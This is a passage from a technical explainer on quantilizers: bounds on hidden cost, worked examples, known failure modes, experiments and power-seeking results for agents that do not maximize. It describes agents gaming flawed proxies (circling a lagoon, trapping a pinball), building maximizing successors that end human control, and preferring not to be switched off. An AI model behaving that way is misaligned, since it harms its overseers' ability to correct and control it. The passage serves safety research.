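The row for *q* = 0.51 gives the same result as the satisficer that drew answers until one scored at least 0.6, since 51% of ordinary answers pass that threshold. A satisficer that searches by drawing from a base distribution is therefore also a quantilizer, but its designer sets a minimum score, and *q* depends on how many ordinary answers reach it. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.63 leaves only C and cuts *q* from 0.51 to 0.02. A quantilizer's designer sets *q* directly, which controls how rare the chosen action can be but doesn't fix its score.

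A quantilizer can sample actions instead of listing every possible one. For example, it can draw 10,000 actions from the base distribution, score them and pick one at random from the best 100, and Taylor's bound still holds. (Best-of-N, which developers use with language models, keeps only the best draw.) Sampling takes a lot of computation when *q* is very small, because finding a one-in-a-million action takes about a million draws. In practice, getting a trustworthy base distribution is harder than sampling from it. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design that someone could build.

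### The bound on hidden cost

A hidden cost is harm that is not included in the proxy objective. The hidden cost *c*(*a*) of an action *a* can be defined as how much worse *a* is than doing nothing, by the designer's real values, or zero if *a* is no worse. The proof requires only that *c*(*a*) is never negative.

The quantilizer takes each action with probability *D*(*a*)/*q* or less, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution:

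*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution.

The guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or what kind of harm they do. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

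Suppose that 1 ordinary action in 10,000 does damage of 1,000,000, that all other actions do none, and that the harmful action has the highest proxy score. An agent that picks actions at random from the base distribution causes expected damage of 1,000,000/10,000 = 100. A 0.01-quantilizer is 100 times as likely to take the harmful action, so its chance of doing so is 1 in 100 and its expected damage is 10,000. A maximizer always takes the harmful action and causes damage of 1,000,000.

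Here the quantilizer's expected damage equals the bound because the harmful action ranks at the very top. If it had ranked in the lower 99%, the quantilizer would never have taken it. The bound covers the worst case, which is the one that matters to a designer who doesn't know where the harmful actions rank.

The example also shows how a designer might choose *q*. Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 20,000, in the same units as the damage.

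| Strategy | Chance of the harmful action | Average proxy score | Expected damage | Score minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (*q* = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 19,900 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| *q* = 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 19,990 | 100,000 | −80,010 |
| Maximizer | certain | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | −980,000 |

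The average score is 20,000 × (1 − *q*/2) and the expected damage is 100/*q*. The average score minus the expected damage is greatest when *q* = √(2 × 100/20,000) = 0.1. Lowering *q* further to 0.01 adds 900 to the average score but 9,000 to the expected damage, which leaves the designer no better off than with plain imitation.

Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford, describes the general pattern in a 2019 post, *When to use quantilization*. If all actions score about the same, imitation is best, because departing from it adds risk without any gain. If the base distribution has no hidden harm, the designer can make *q* as small as they like. Between these extremes, quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions score much better than average. With infinitely many possible actions and any hidden harm, taking *q* all the way to zero would be worthwhile only if the score rose faster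 than 1/*q*, which would require ordinary actions to have an infinite average score.

To find the best *q*, the designer has to know roughly how much hidden cost ordinary behavior carries. When *q* is 0.1, expected damage can be up to ten times that cost. A designer who estimated the cost at 100 when it was really 1,000 would expect damage of at most 1,000, but the limit would be 10,000. If the guaranteed total is negative even at the best *q*, the designer does better to leave the system switched off.

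### Strange plans and maximizing helpers

The bound is most useful for plans that score well but that people almost never carry out. In MIRI's example, a system has the task of curing cancer, but its imperfect goal also gives a high score to lowering cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease. A maximizer takes that route if it scores best. If the base distribution gives the route a probability of one in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in 10 million.

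The same reasoning applies to the objection that satisficers can meet their threshold by building or becoming a maximizer. As MIRI puts it, maximizing may be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. Handing control to a maximizer may have high enough expected utility to be in the top fraction, but quantilizing can make it at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If a person would do it once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that person's behavior does it at most once in 10,000.

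This answers Armstrong's argument when the quantilizer makes only one decision, because it has a definite and usually small probability of picking a maximizing successor. But that probability adds up over many decisions, and building a maximizer may not be unlikely under the base distribution if people often build them.

Taylor's paper also describes a variant that limits the system's impact only within a chosen domain. MIRI says this might provide much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm, because the system could still have large effects elsewhere. Unlike the original bound, this variant requires the designer to know which domain contains the dangers.

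### Why no other rule does better

Suppose a designer requires that expected hidden cost never exceed 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. Taylor also proved that, of all the strategies that meet this requirement, the *q*-quantilizer has the highest expected utility by the proxy objective.

To see why, suppose a strategy makes some action *a*\* more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does. The hidden costs might all fall on *a*\*, and then the strategy's expected cost would also be more than 1/*q* times the base distribution's, which breaks the requirement. A strategy that meets the requirement must therefore keep every action's probability at or below *D*(*a*)/*q*. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible under that limit by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities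 add up to 1.

This also explains why the quantilizer draws at random. A rule that always picks the same action gives it a probability of 1. If the action's base probability was one in a million, the rule makes the action, and any hidden harm it causes, a million times as likely. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a robot's joint, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so the increase has no limit.

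A designer might try to avoid this by giving the system credit for ordinary behavior, for example by having it choose the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) + λ log *D*(*a*), where *U* is the proxy score and λ sets how much being ordinary counts. This makes bizarre actions less attractive, but the system still picks the single action that scores highest. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) found that the published algorithms for combining optimization with imitation were all variations on such a weighted sum, and showed that they can incur arbitrarily severe losses when the proxy is wrong.

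Choosing at random can improve the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple demonstration. In it, an agent moves between states and observes a reward in each, but in a few states the observed reward is false. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may spend all its time in a false one, and in the worst case it loses nearly all the reward it could have had. The paper's "quantilising agent" first explores until it has seen every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a set level. If 100 states exceed that level and at most 4 of them are false, the agent has at least a 96% chance of settling in a state whose observed reward is true, even if the highest-scoring state is false.

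In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Alex Altair asked why a quantilizer should keep the very top actions, since the strangest ones are likely to be among them. The quantilizer could instead draw from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th.

In the example with scores up to 20,000, the harmful action has the highest score, so a quantilizer that cuts off the top 1% never takes it and averages 18,900 with no damage. If the harmful action were at the 95th percentile instead, this quantilizer would be slightly more likely to take it than an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer, because it chooses from a narrower band, and the total would be 17,789 instead of 18,000. Cutting off the top therefore improves the outcome if the harm is concentrated there, but worsens the guarantee if it isn't. Goodhart's law gives some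 reason to expect the harm to be concentrated at the top. One reply to Altair agreed that cutting off the top can be optimal if the proxy becomes inaccurate quickly enough.

The reply expresses dissatisfaction with the usual reason for guarding against the worst possible hidden costs, and hope for alternatives based on other kinds of knowledge about the proxy. In one example, the designer knows that the proxy is the true value plus random noise, and knows the distributions of both. The designer can then calculate the best percentile and have the system always take the action at that percentile, though small mistakes about the distributions sometimes change the result greatly.

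### When the proxy also misses benefits

Taylor's proof assumes that the proxy objective can omit harms but not benefits. Carey's paper drops that assumption. It treats an action's true value as the sum of an explicit reward, *U*, which the proxy measures, and an implicit reward, *I*, which the proxy omits. *I* is negative for a hidden harm and positive for a hidden benefit.

Human demonstrations of the task serve as the base distribution. The designer doesn't know *I*, but trusts the demonstrations enough to assume that *I* averages at least −*k* across them, for some number *k*. Carey reasons that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it in the demonstrations. Without some such assumption, no strategy could guarantee anything. Carey calls finding the strategy with the best worst case a "robust reward problem", and solves it for three assumptions about *I*.

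| What the designer knows about *I* | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average of *U* + *I* |
|---|---|---|
| Never above *c* | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average *U*, minus *k*/*q*, minus *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Never below −*c* | Optimizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest *U* minus *c*, or demonstrators' average *U* minus *k* |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | Demonstrators' average *U* minus *k* |

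**Hidden value has an upper limit, *c*.** When *c* = 0, this is Taylor's original case. For a larger *c*, the proof applies Taylor's bound to the amount by which each action's hidden value falls short of *c*, which is never negative. This shortfall averages at most *k* + *c* over the demonstrations, so it averages at most (*k* + *c*)/*q* under the quantilizer.

If *k* = 100, *c* = 50 and *q* = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1,500, so *I* averages at least 50 − 1,500 = −1,450. If hidden benefits were impossible, this lower bound would be −1,000. Their possibility weakens the guarantee because benefits in some demonstrations can mask larger harms in others. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, though the best *q* may be 1, which is imitation. A strategy that ever takes an action absent from the demonstrations has no guarantee, because the demonstrations give no information about how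 harmful that action is.

**Hidden value has only a lower limit.** The demonstrations may then contain enormous hidden benefits, possibly all from actions with low proxy scores. A 0.1-quantilizer drops those actions, so every action it keeps might have the worst possible hidden value, −*c*, even though the demonstrations have a good average.

With scores spread between 0 and 20,000, the quantilizer can guarantee only 19,000 − *c*. An optimizer guarantees 20,000 − *c*, so a designer who has to assume the worst about every remaining action may as well take the highest-scoring one. Imitation keeps all the demonstrated actions, including those with hidden benefits, and guarantees 10,000 − 100 = 9,900. If *c* is 5,000, optimizing is better, with a guarantee of 15,000. If *c* is 50,000, imitating is better. (As printed, Carey's theorem says that no strategy can guarantee more than either of these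 two. The proof supports the weaker claim that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of them.)

**Hidden value has no limit.** In this case even a slight departure from imitation can be disastrous. Suppose demonstrators choose equally often between two actions, and a system takes the first 51% of the time. The first action might have a hidden value of −1,000,000 and the second +1,000,000. The demonstrators then average zero and the system averages −20,000. Multiplying both hidden values by a thousand leaves the demonstrators' average at zero but lowers the system's to −20 million, and larger multipliers lower it without limit. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.99 has the same problem.

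These results compare guarantees, and a strategy without one can still do well in practice. In Carey's experiments with three simulated games, quantilizers beat optimizers even where the theorems gave no guarantee.

### Which tasks fit which case

A general-purpose AI system acting on its own belongs in the case with no limits. *When to use quantilization*, by Carey, argues that its actions could have complicated effects far into the future, which could be astronomically good or bad. By this argument, only imitation is safe in theory. Carey suggests projects that imitate human reasoning, such as simulating a human brain or "factored cognition", which breaks a hard problem into small pieces for people or imitations of people to solve. The drawback is that such systems could think much faster than people but not much better.

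The case with only a lower limit fits a fund that gives small grants for research with no serious dangers. The fund can't lose more than it spends, and one unpromising project may be enormously valuable. A quantilizer that ranked projects by expected publications and dropped the bottom 90% might drop that project. Carey regards a firm limit on losses as unrealistic for AI actions in general, and few tasks outside such a controlled setting have one.

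Quantilizing suits tasks in which the proxy errs mainly by overstating how well the system has done. In one of Carey's games, a version of video pinball, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table indefinitely. The designer wants a high score without this trick, so the hidden value is negative when the system uses the trick and zero otherwise. Software that has to pass automated tests is similar, because code that passes every test may still be badly broken but is seldom far better than its test results suggest. Taylor's example of a trading system that makes money and causes a market crash also fits, provided that ordinary trades seldom bring large benefits to anyone else.

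Carey lists the conditions a task must meet for quantilizing to be worth using. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough. Between them, the proxy and the demonstrations must capture everything important, and the system must not make rare but enormous hidden benefits any rarer. The score must also rise steeply enough among the better actions to justify departing from imitation. Carey thought it an open question whether any of the tasks that matter most for AI safety meet all these conditions.

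A discussion below the post applied the idea to hiring a teacher. A school could choose at random among teachers whose students score above some level on tests, instead of hiring the one whose students score highest. This limits the harm from teachers who get high scores by drilling students for the test, as long as the total amount of such "counterfeit performance" among the candidates is fixed. But teachers who know how the school hires can all start drilling, and then the hidden harm in the base distribution may have no limit. The theorems take *k* as given, so they don't protect against people changing the behavior that makes up the base distribution in response to the measure.

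## Where quantilizers fail

Taylor's bound applies to a single decision, and it is only useful if ordinary actions do little hidden harm and *q* isn't too small. When MIRI announced the paper, it acknowledged that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad results. Other researchers have since found more cases where the bound guarantees nothing useful. Most of these problems can be partly fixed, but the fix usually makes the system less useful.

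### Many decisions in a row

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can make each action up to ten times as likely as it is in ordinary human behavior, so over ten independent choices it can make a sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as likely. A sequence that people would carry out once in ten billion attempts could therefore become certain, and the expected hidden harm could be ten billion times as large.

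The designer can instead have the quantilizer rank complete plans and draw one from the top 10%. No plan then becomes more than ten times as likely, however many steps it has, but the system scores lower. Suppose a plan involves ten choices, and for each choice the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Method | Average total score | Largest increase in any sequence's probability |
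|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.0 | none |
| Quantilize each choice, *q* = 0.794 | 6.0 | 10 times |
| Quantilize the whole plan, *q* = 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 times |
| Quantilize each choice, *q* = 0.1 | 9.5 | 10^10 times |

Most of the last row's gain over imitation comes from giving up the guarantee. The gain from ranking whole plans also becomes smaller relative to the total as plans get longer. Over 100 such choices, the top 10% of plans average about 55 out of 100, compared with 50 for imitation.

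The factor of 10^10 is a worst case, in which all the harm comes from one particular combination of actions. If each action instead adds its own harm to the total, quantilizing every choice with *q* = 0.1 causes at most ten times the ordinary total, even over thousands of choices.

Taylor warned in 2015 that this assumption can be dangerous. In Taylor's example, an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. A system that sold at the right minutes could write the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as in the base distribution, so a designer who assumed that harms add up would conclude that the system was at most twice as harmful as random trading. Taylor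 did not expect a system that quantilized each trade separately to write such code, but the assumption doesn't rule it out.

### Kosoy's version for long-running systems

In 2018 the AI safety theorist Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to long sequences of connected decisions. Kosoy models the world as a Markov decision process. The world is in one of a finite number of states, each action leads to a new state with known probabilities, and each state gives a known reward. Each state may also carry a hidden penalty, and Kosoy measures total harm as the average penalty over time.

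The designer supplies a reference policy, such as the way a person would behave in each state. The system compares how much of its time it would spend in each state with how much the reference policy would. It then chooses the policy π that maximizes

average reward of π − η × *M*(π).

*M*(π) is the largest ratio, across all states, of the time π spends in a state to the time the human reference policy spends there. The number η is the designer's upper limit on the reference policy's average hidden penalty. If *M*(π) is 5, π spends at most five times as long in any state as the reference policy does, so π's average hidden penalty is at most 5η.

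Suppose a warehouse robot can stand idle (reward 0), work at normal speed (0.5) or work at top speed (1), and can divide its time among these in any proportion. Under the reference policy, it is idle 50% of the time, at normal speed 49% and at top speed 1%. Let η be 0.01.

| Policy | Average reward | *M* | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the reference policy | 0.255 | 1 | 0.245 |
| 98% normal speed, 2% top speed | 0.51 | 2 | 0.49 |
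| Always top speed | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The second policy has the best guarantee, because going beyond twice the usual amount of top speed adds more to the possible penalty than to the reward. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the robot keeps running. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. Therefore, quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimizing.

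A state that the reference policy never visits makes *M* infinite, so the system must never enter it. The designer also needs to know how the world works and how often a person would be in each state, which is difficult outside a small model.

The method still assumes that harm belongs to individual states and averages out over time. If the states in the share-trading example record only the current price, the method cannot account for the hidden program. The designer could include the complete record of trades in the state, but any particular record is so improbable under the reference policy that *M* could again become enormous. The system would then have to imitate the reference policy very closely.

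### Tasks that ordinary actions almost never achieve

A humanoid robot that receives random motor commands will almost always twitch on the floor. If one random sequence of commands in a trillion makes a cup of coffee, a quantilizer with that base distribution needs a *q* of about 10^-12 to make coffee reliably. Its expected hidden cost can then be a trillion times that of a robot twitching on the floor, a limit too high to offer much protection.

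A better base distribution helps a great deal. Suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer that imitates them with *q* = 0.25 draws only from successful attempts, and its hidden cost is at most four times theirs. But people can't demonstrate curing a disease that nobody knows how to cure, and a system meant to find a cure has to depart from the demonstrations by a very large factor.

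The online explainer *explained simply quantilizers* says a quantilizer is very unlikely to do anything extreme because it picks from many mild actions and very few extreme ones, but this holds only if most high-scoring actions are also mild. Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, points out that the base distribution must be safe both on average and among the plans that accomplish something interesting.

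Suppose one plan in a million accomplishes the task, and half of those plans are dangerous. The base distribution looks very safe, since only one plan in two million is dangerous. But with *q* = 10^-6, the quantilizer draws only from plans that work and picks a dangerous one half the time.

A larger *q* gives less protection than it seems to. With *q* = 0.01, only one draw in 10,000 accomplishes the task, and one in 20,000 is dangerous. But a user who wants the task done will discard the useless plans and run the system again. After about 10,000 runs it will produce a plan that works, and that plan has the same 50% chance of being dangerous as it would with a smaller *q*.

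If people achieve the task in one attempt in ten, and only one successful attempt in 10,000 is dangerous, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 succeeds every time with a one in 10,000 risk of danger. Quantilizing is therefore best suited to making a system reliable at tasks people can already do sometimes.

### Choosing *q*

Stuart Armstrong, whose argument about satisficers started much of this debate, described three ways a quantilizer can fail even when it makes only one decision.

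If *q* is too high, the system keeps too many mediocre actions and achieves little, but if *q* is too low, it keeps only actions with high hidden costs. In the earlier example with three answers, true quality was highest when *q* was about one half. The designer can see the proxy score at each setting but not the hidden cost, and so can't find the best *q* from the scores alone.

The third failure occurs with a hopeless proxy, meaning one where every high-scoring action does serious hidden harm. Suppose a company ranks its drivers' trips by speed on a route where they can beat the usual time only by breaking the speed limit. The fastest 10% of trips are all dangerous, and so are the fastest 1%. No choice of *q* below 1 is likely to improve on ordinary driving, so the company needs a different measure.

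Armstrong also considered a different rule, under which the system chooses among all actions that score within a set percentage of the maximum. This rule is less likely to keep mediocre actions but more likely to keep only harmful ones. In a boat-racing game, for example, a learning system found that it could score more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. According to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a system that would accept a score 20% below the maximum could choose from a wide range of winning strategies. If circling had scored ten times as much as winning, the system could have chosen only among ways of circling.

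As a remedy, Armstrong proposes arranging the task so that at least one safe plan comes close to the maximum. A designer who wants one paperclip can cap the utility at one paperclip and leave some steel, simple machinery and a robotic arm within reach. People can be fairly confident that this equipment is enough to make one. If one safe plan nearly reaches the cap, many similar plans probably do too, and the system can choose among them.

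Whether this works depends on how the quantilizer handles ties. Suppose half of all ordinary plans reach the cap exactly and *q* is 0.1. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer that chooses among tied plans in proportion to their base probabilities, so it draws from the whole successful half and makes no plan more than twice as likely as before. Taylor's and Carey's definitions break ties arbitrarily, so the quantilizer might keep any fifth of the successful plans, even the strangest, and make them ten times as likely.

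Real plans will rarely tie, though. A plan that makes a paperclip with probability 0.9999 has slightly higher expected utility than a less elaborate one that does so with probability 0.999, so a quantilizer with a small *q* will favor the more elaborate plan. Rounding expected utilities before ranking them would restore the ties, but the designer would then have to decide how coarsely to round, which amounts to choosing a threshold.

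### Where the base distribution comes from

Most discussions suggest using the probability that a person would take each action as the quantilizer's base distribution. A critic objected that a very good model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty. If it gives that action a probability of 99.9%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes any other action at most 1% of the time, so it can hardly improve on the person. A worse model would spread its predictions more widely, but because of its own mistakes rather than variation in the person's behavior.

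One reply is that people could easily have acted differently, often because a plan happened not to occur to them. A designer could ask the model what the person would do under many slightly different conditions, such as with the options in another order, after hearing a few random words, or in a slightly warmer room. The variation in the answers would supply the base distribution. This can go wrong when the altered condition matters to the decision. For example, changing the temperature would worsen a person's choice about whether to wear a jacket. The researcher who suggested the method thought it would be fine in most cases and that a designer could vary different conditions for different kinds of decision.

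Quantilizing also amplifies errors in the model. Suppose the model predicts that a person would take some destructive action once in 10,000 times, when in fact the person would never take it. A system that imitates the model takes the action once in 10,000 times. If the action scores in the top 1%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes it once in 100 times. Taylor's bound compares the quantilizer with the model of the person, so it doesn't protect against errors in the model.

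Sampling takes a long time when *q* is very small, so a designer would want the system to search for good actions directly. The designer then has to make sure that the system still chooses actions with the right probabilities. One suggestion, made in response to Taylor's work, is to train a second system that bets on whether each action came from the AI or from the base distribution. The AI learns to choose high-scoring actions on which the second system can't win much. This resembles ordinary machine-learning practice, but it limits only the differences that the second system can learn to detect.

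### An optimizer with a few bits of output

In a 2021 LessWrong post, itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer with a very short output. With *q* = 2^-*n*, it should do about as well as an optimizer that can specify its strategy in about *n* bits. That is fewer than seven bits for *q* = 0.01, and about 30 bits, or four characters of text, for a *q* of one in a billion.

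The argument takes a random string of bits as the base distribution and compares the two systems in each direction.

- Suppose the best strategy that an optimizer can describe in *n* bits is *s*. A random string begins with those *n* bits with probability 2^-*n*. If the system ignores whatever follows them, strategies at least as good as *s* make up at least that fraction of the base distribution. A quantilizer with *q* = 2^-*n* therefore does at least as well as *s*.
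- Suppose a fixed computer program generates a long list of random-looking strategies. About one in 2^*n* of them will be in the top 2^-*n*, so the first one probably appears within the first few times 2^*n* entries. Stating its position on the list takes about *n* bits. An optimizer can therefore specify a strategy that a quantilizer might have chosen, or a better one.

Both steps need some extra bits, for example to describe the program that generates the list. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with that approach.

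The comparison is between the two systems' scores, and systems with almost equal scores can do very different amounts of hidden damage. In the earlier example with a rare harmful action, a maximizer scored only 0.5% more than a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 but caused 100 times the expected damage.

The extra bits matter much more for harm than for the length of a message. Each bit doubles the number of strategies the optimizer can choose from and can double the worst-case increase in hidden harm, so twenty extra bits can multiply the possible harm by about a million. Two systems that are equivalent "up to a constant" number of bits can therefore have very different guarantees.

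The choice of base distribution matters even more. Random strings of computer code are a poor guide to safe behavior, so a quantilizer based on them offers little protection to begin with. A commenter replied that a quantilizer could instead imitate people, so that the optimizer's few bits would only select among things a person might do. If a system draws 2^*n* fresh samples from a human base distribution and an optimizer picks one, no action becomes more than 2^*n* times as likely as it was under that distribution, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* = 2^-*n*. This restriction preserves Taylor's guarantee, so the comparison gives no reason to reject quantilizers that imitate people.

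### Handing over to a maximizer

MIRI argues that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, will avoid handing control to a maximizer if the base distribution makes that "bizarre". But a quantilizer still ranks actions by expected utility, and building a maximizing successor will often rank near the top. A smaller change, such as lowering its own *q*, may rank there too. A quantilizer therefore doesn't prefer to keep its own way of deciding, which means it isn't reflectively stable. Its only protection against such changes is that people rarely make them.

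That protection weakens as the number of decisions grows. In the earlier example, a person would hand control to a maximizer once in a million decisions, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one handover can reach 63%. A single handover may be enough to lose control permanently, because a maximizer has little reason to give it back.

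Ranking whole plans with the same *q* doesn't solve this. A person who makes 10,000 decisions has about a 1% chance of handing over at some point. The upper limit on the quantilizer's chance is 100 times that, or almost 100%, so the guarantee provides no useful protection. Ranking whole plans prevents the quantilizer from assembling a very improbable combination of steps, but it can't make a single rare act safe when there are thousands of chances to commit it.

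A handover may also be less unusual than the argument assumes. An engineer who has to plan delivery routes will ordinarily run an optimization program, so a model of engineers will give that action a high probability. This is harmless when the available programs are weak. If much stronger ones become available, the same action may become dangerous even though it is common in records of past engineering work.

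Turner's point applies here too. Handing the work over to a powerful optimizer may be rare among all attempts at a difficult task but common among the successful ones. If one attempt in a million succeeds, and nine out of ten successful attempts rely on building such an optimizer, a quantilizer with *q* = 10^-6 will build one 90% of the time.

A designer could remove handovers from the base distribution, since a quantilizer never takes an action with zero probability. But the designer would then need to define which programs count as dangerous optimizers, and forbidding a satisficer to build them raised the same difficulty. MIRI's answer is good for a system that makes a limited number of decisions on tasks people normally do themselves, but much weaker for one that runs for years, writes software or works on problems that people can't solve.

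### Experiments from 2017 and 2019

Early experiments tested quantilizers in small simulated worlds. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, an agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four "goal" tiles give a true reward of 0.9. One false tile appears to give 1 but has a true reward of 0, and every other tile gives 0.1. The quantilizing agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps and measured its average true reward.

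| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which learns to maximize observed reward | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning, which adds randomness to each move | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the false tile. The quantilising agent usually did much better, especially with several goal tiles. Its results varied widely from run to run, however, because it sometimes settled on the false tile. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, it averaged only 0.049, although choosing evenly between the goal tile and the false tile would give about 0.45.

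The paper also proves a guarantee for easier worlds, in which high rewards are common and the agent can stay in any state. If at most 0.1% of states in such a world are false, a suitable δ limits the agent's long-run loss to about 6% of the maximum reward. The guarantee does not cover the grid, because most of its tiles gave a reward of only 0.1.

Randomness alone is not enough. In the paper's example, one of many actions leads to a good state and all the others lead to the same false state. Softmax chooses among actions, so it nearly always ends up in the false state, while the quantilising agent chooses between the two states and reaches the good one half the time. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over actions would do no better than softmax, because nearly all its top-ranked actions would lead to the false state. Choosing at random among whole strategies can fail for the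 same reason, if many high-scoring strategies get their reward from the same false state. The paper describes a general agent that avoids this by ensuring that its candidate strategies get their rewards from different states, but according to the paper, the computation is too demanding for practical use.

Carey's 2019 experiments used human demonstrations of three games, each with a deliberately flawed proxy.

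| Game | Human trajectories | Proxy | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers achieved higher true rewards than the maximizers, which exploited the proxy in all three games. In Hopper, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but larger values of *q* gave little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" overstates the results, since imitation was one of the baselines.

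Video Pinball was the only game in which Taylor's guarantee applied, so in theory quantilizing should have done best there. But these quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the highest-scoring demonstrations, and they only approximated the distribution in Taylor's theorem. The amount of data may also have mattered. With *q* = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Copying the highest-scoring demonstrations also helped in Hopper because people who leaned further forward tended to be better players.

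## Why agents that do not maximize may still seek power

Alex Turner argued in 2021 that under many rules for choosing a good-enough option, an agent will tend to gain power first, for most of the goals it might have. He therefore found little reassurance in satisficing, even though a system that settles for enough would seem to need far fewer resources than a maximizer.

### Instrumental convergence

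Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things are useful for almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the usual examples. An agent cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips if someone has switched it off, so staying on serves both goals. Resources and information also help with most goals, and an agent is more likely to achieve most goals if it keeps them. Nick Bostrom inferred in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things, whatever their final goals. Most of these things are forms of power, in the sense of an ability to achieve one's goals.

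In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for agents that act optimally. Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he survives and can later reach a cherry or an apple. Survival leads to two of the three possible endings, so it is the best choice under most ways of assigning values to them.

Turner then noticed that the argument doesn't depend on choosing the best option. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli attribute the tendency to seek power to retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal changes which outcomes it chooses.

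### Three fruits and a threshold

Suppose a robot can take a cherry from a crate beside it, or cross a bridge and then take either an apple or a banana. Crossing gives the robot more options, so it represents gaining power. One fruit is worth 10 to the robot, another 5 and the third 0, so there are six possible utility functions. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the two fruits worth more than that.

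| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Maximizer takes | Satisficer takes the cherry | Satisficer takes the apple or banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Cherry | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Cherry | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Banana | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Banana | 0% | 100% |

The maximizer crosses the bridge in four versions out of six. The satisficer is more likely to cross than to stay in two versions and equally likely to do either in four, and no version makes it more likely to stay. (A caption in the paper puts the share that strictly favors the larger set at two-thirds for satisficing too, but its own figures show one-third, with the rest tied.)

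Averaged over the six versions, both agents cross the bridge two-thirds of the time, and moving the satisficer's threshold doesn't change that. The satisficer's rule treats the fruits alike, so it chooses each one a third of the time on average, and two of the three are across the bridge. With a threshold of 7, only the best fruit passes and the satisficer behaves exactly like the maximizer. With a threshold of 0, every fruit passes and the satisficer crosses two-thirds of the time whatever its utilities are.

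### What the proof needs

The proof uses two conditions.

1. If two outcomes exchange utilities, they also exchange their chances of selection. A robot that takes the cherry half the time would take the apple half the time if the two fruits exchanged utilities.
2. Adding outcomes to a set never lowers the chance that the agent picks something from that set. This is true of any probability.

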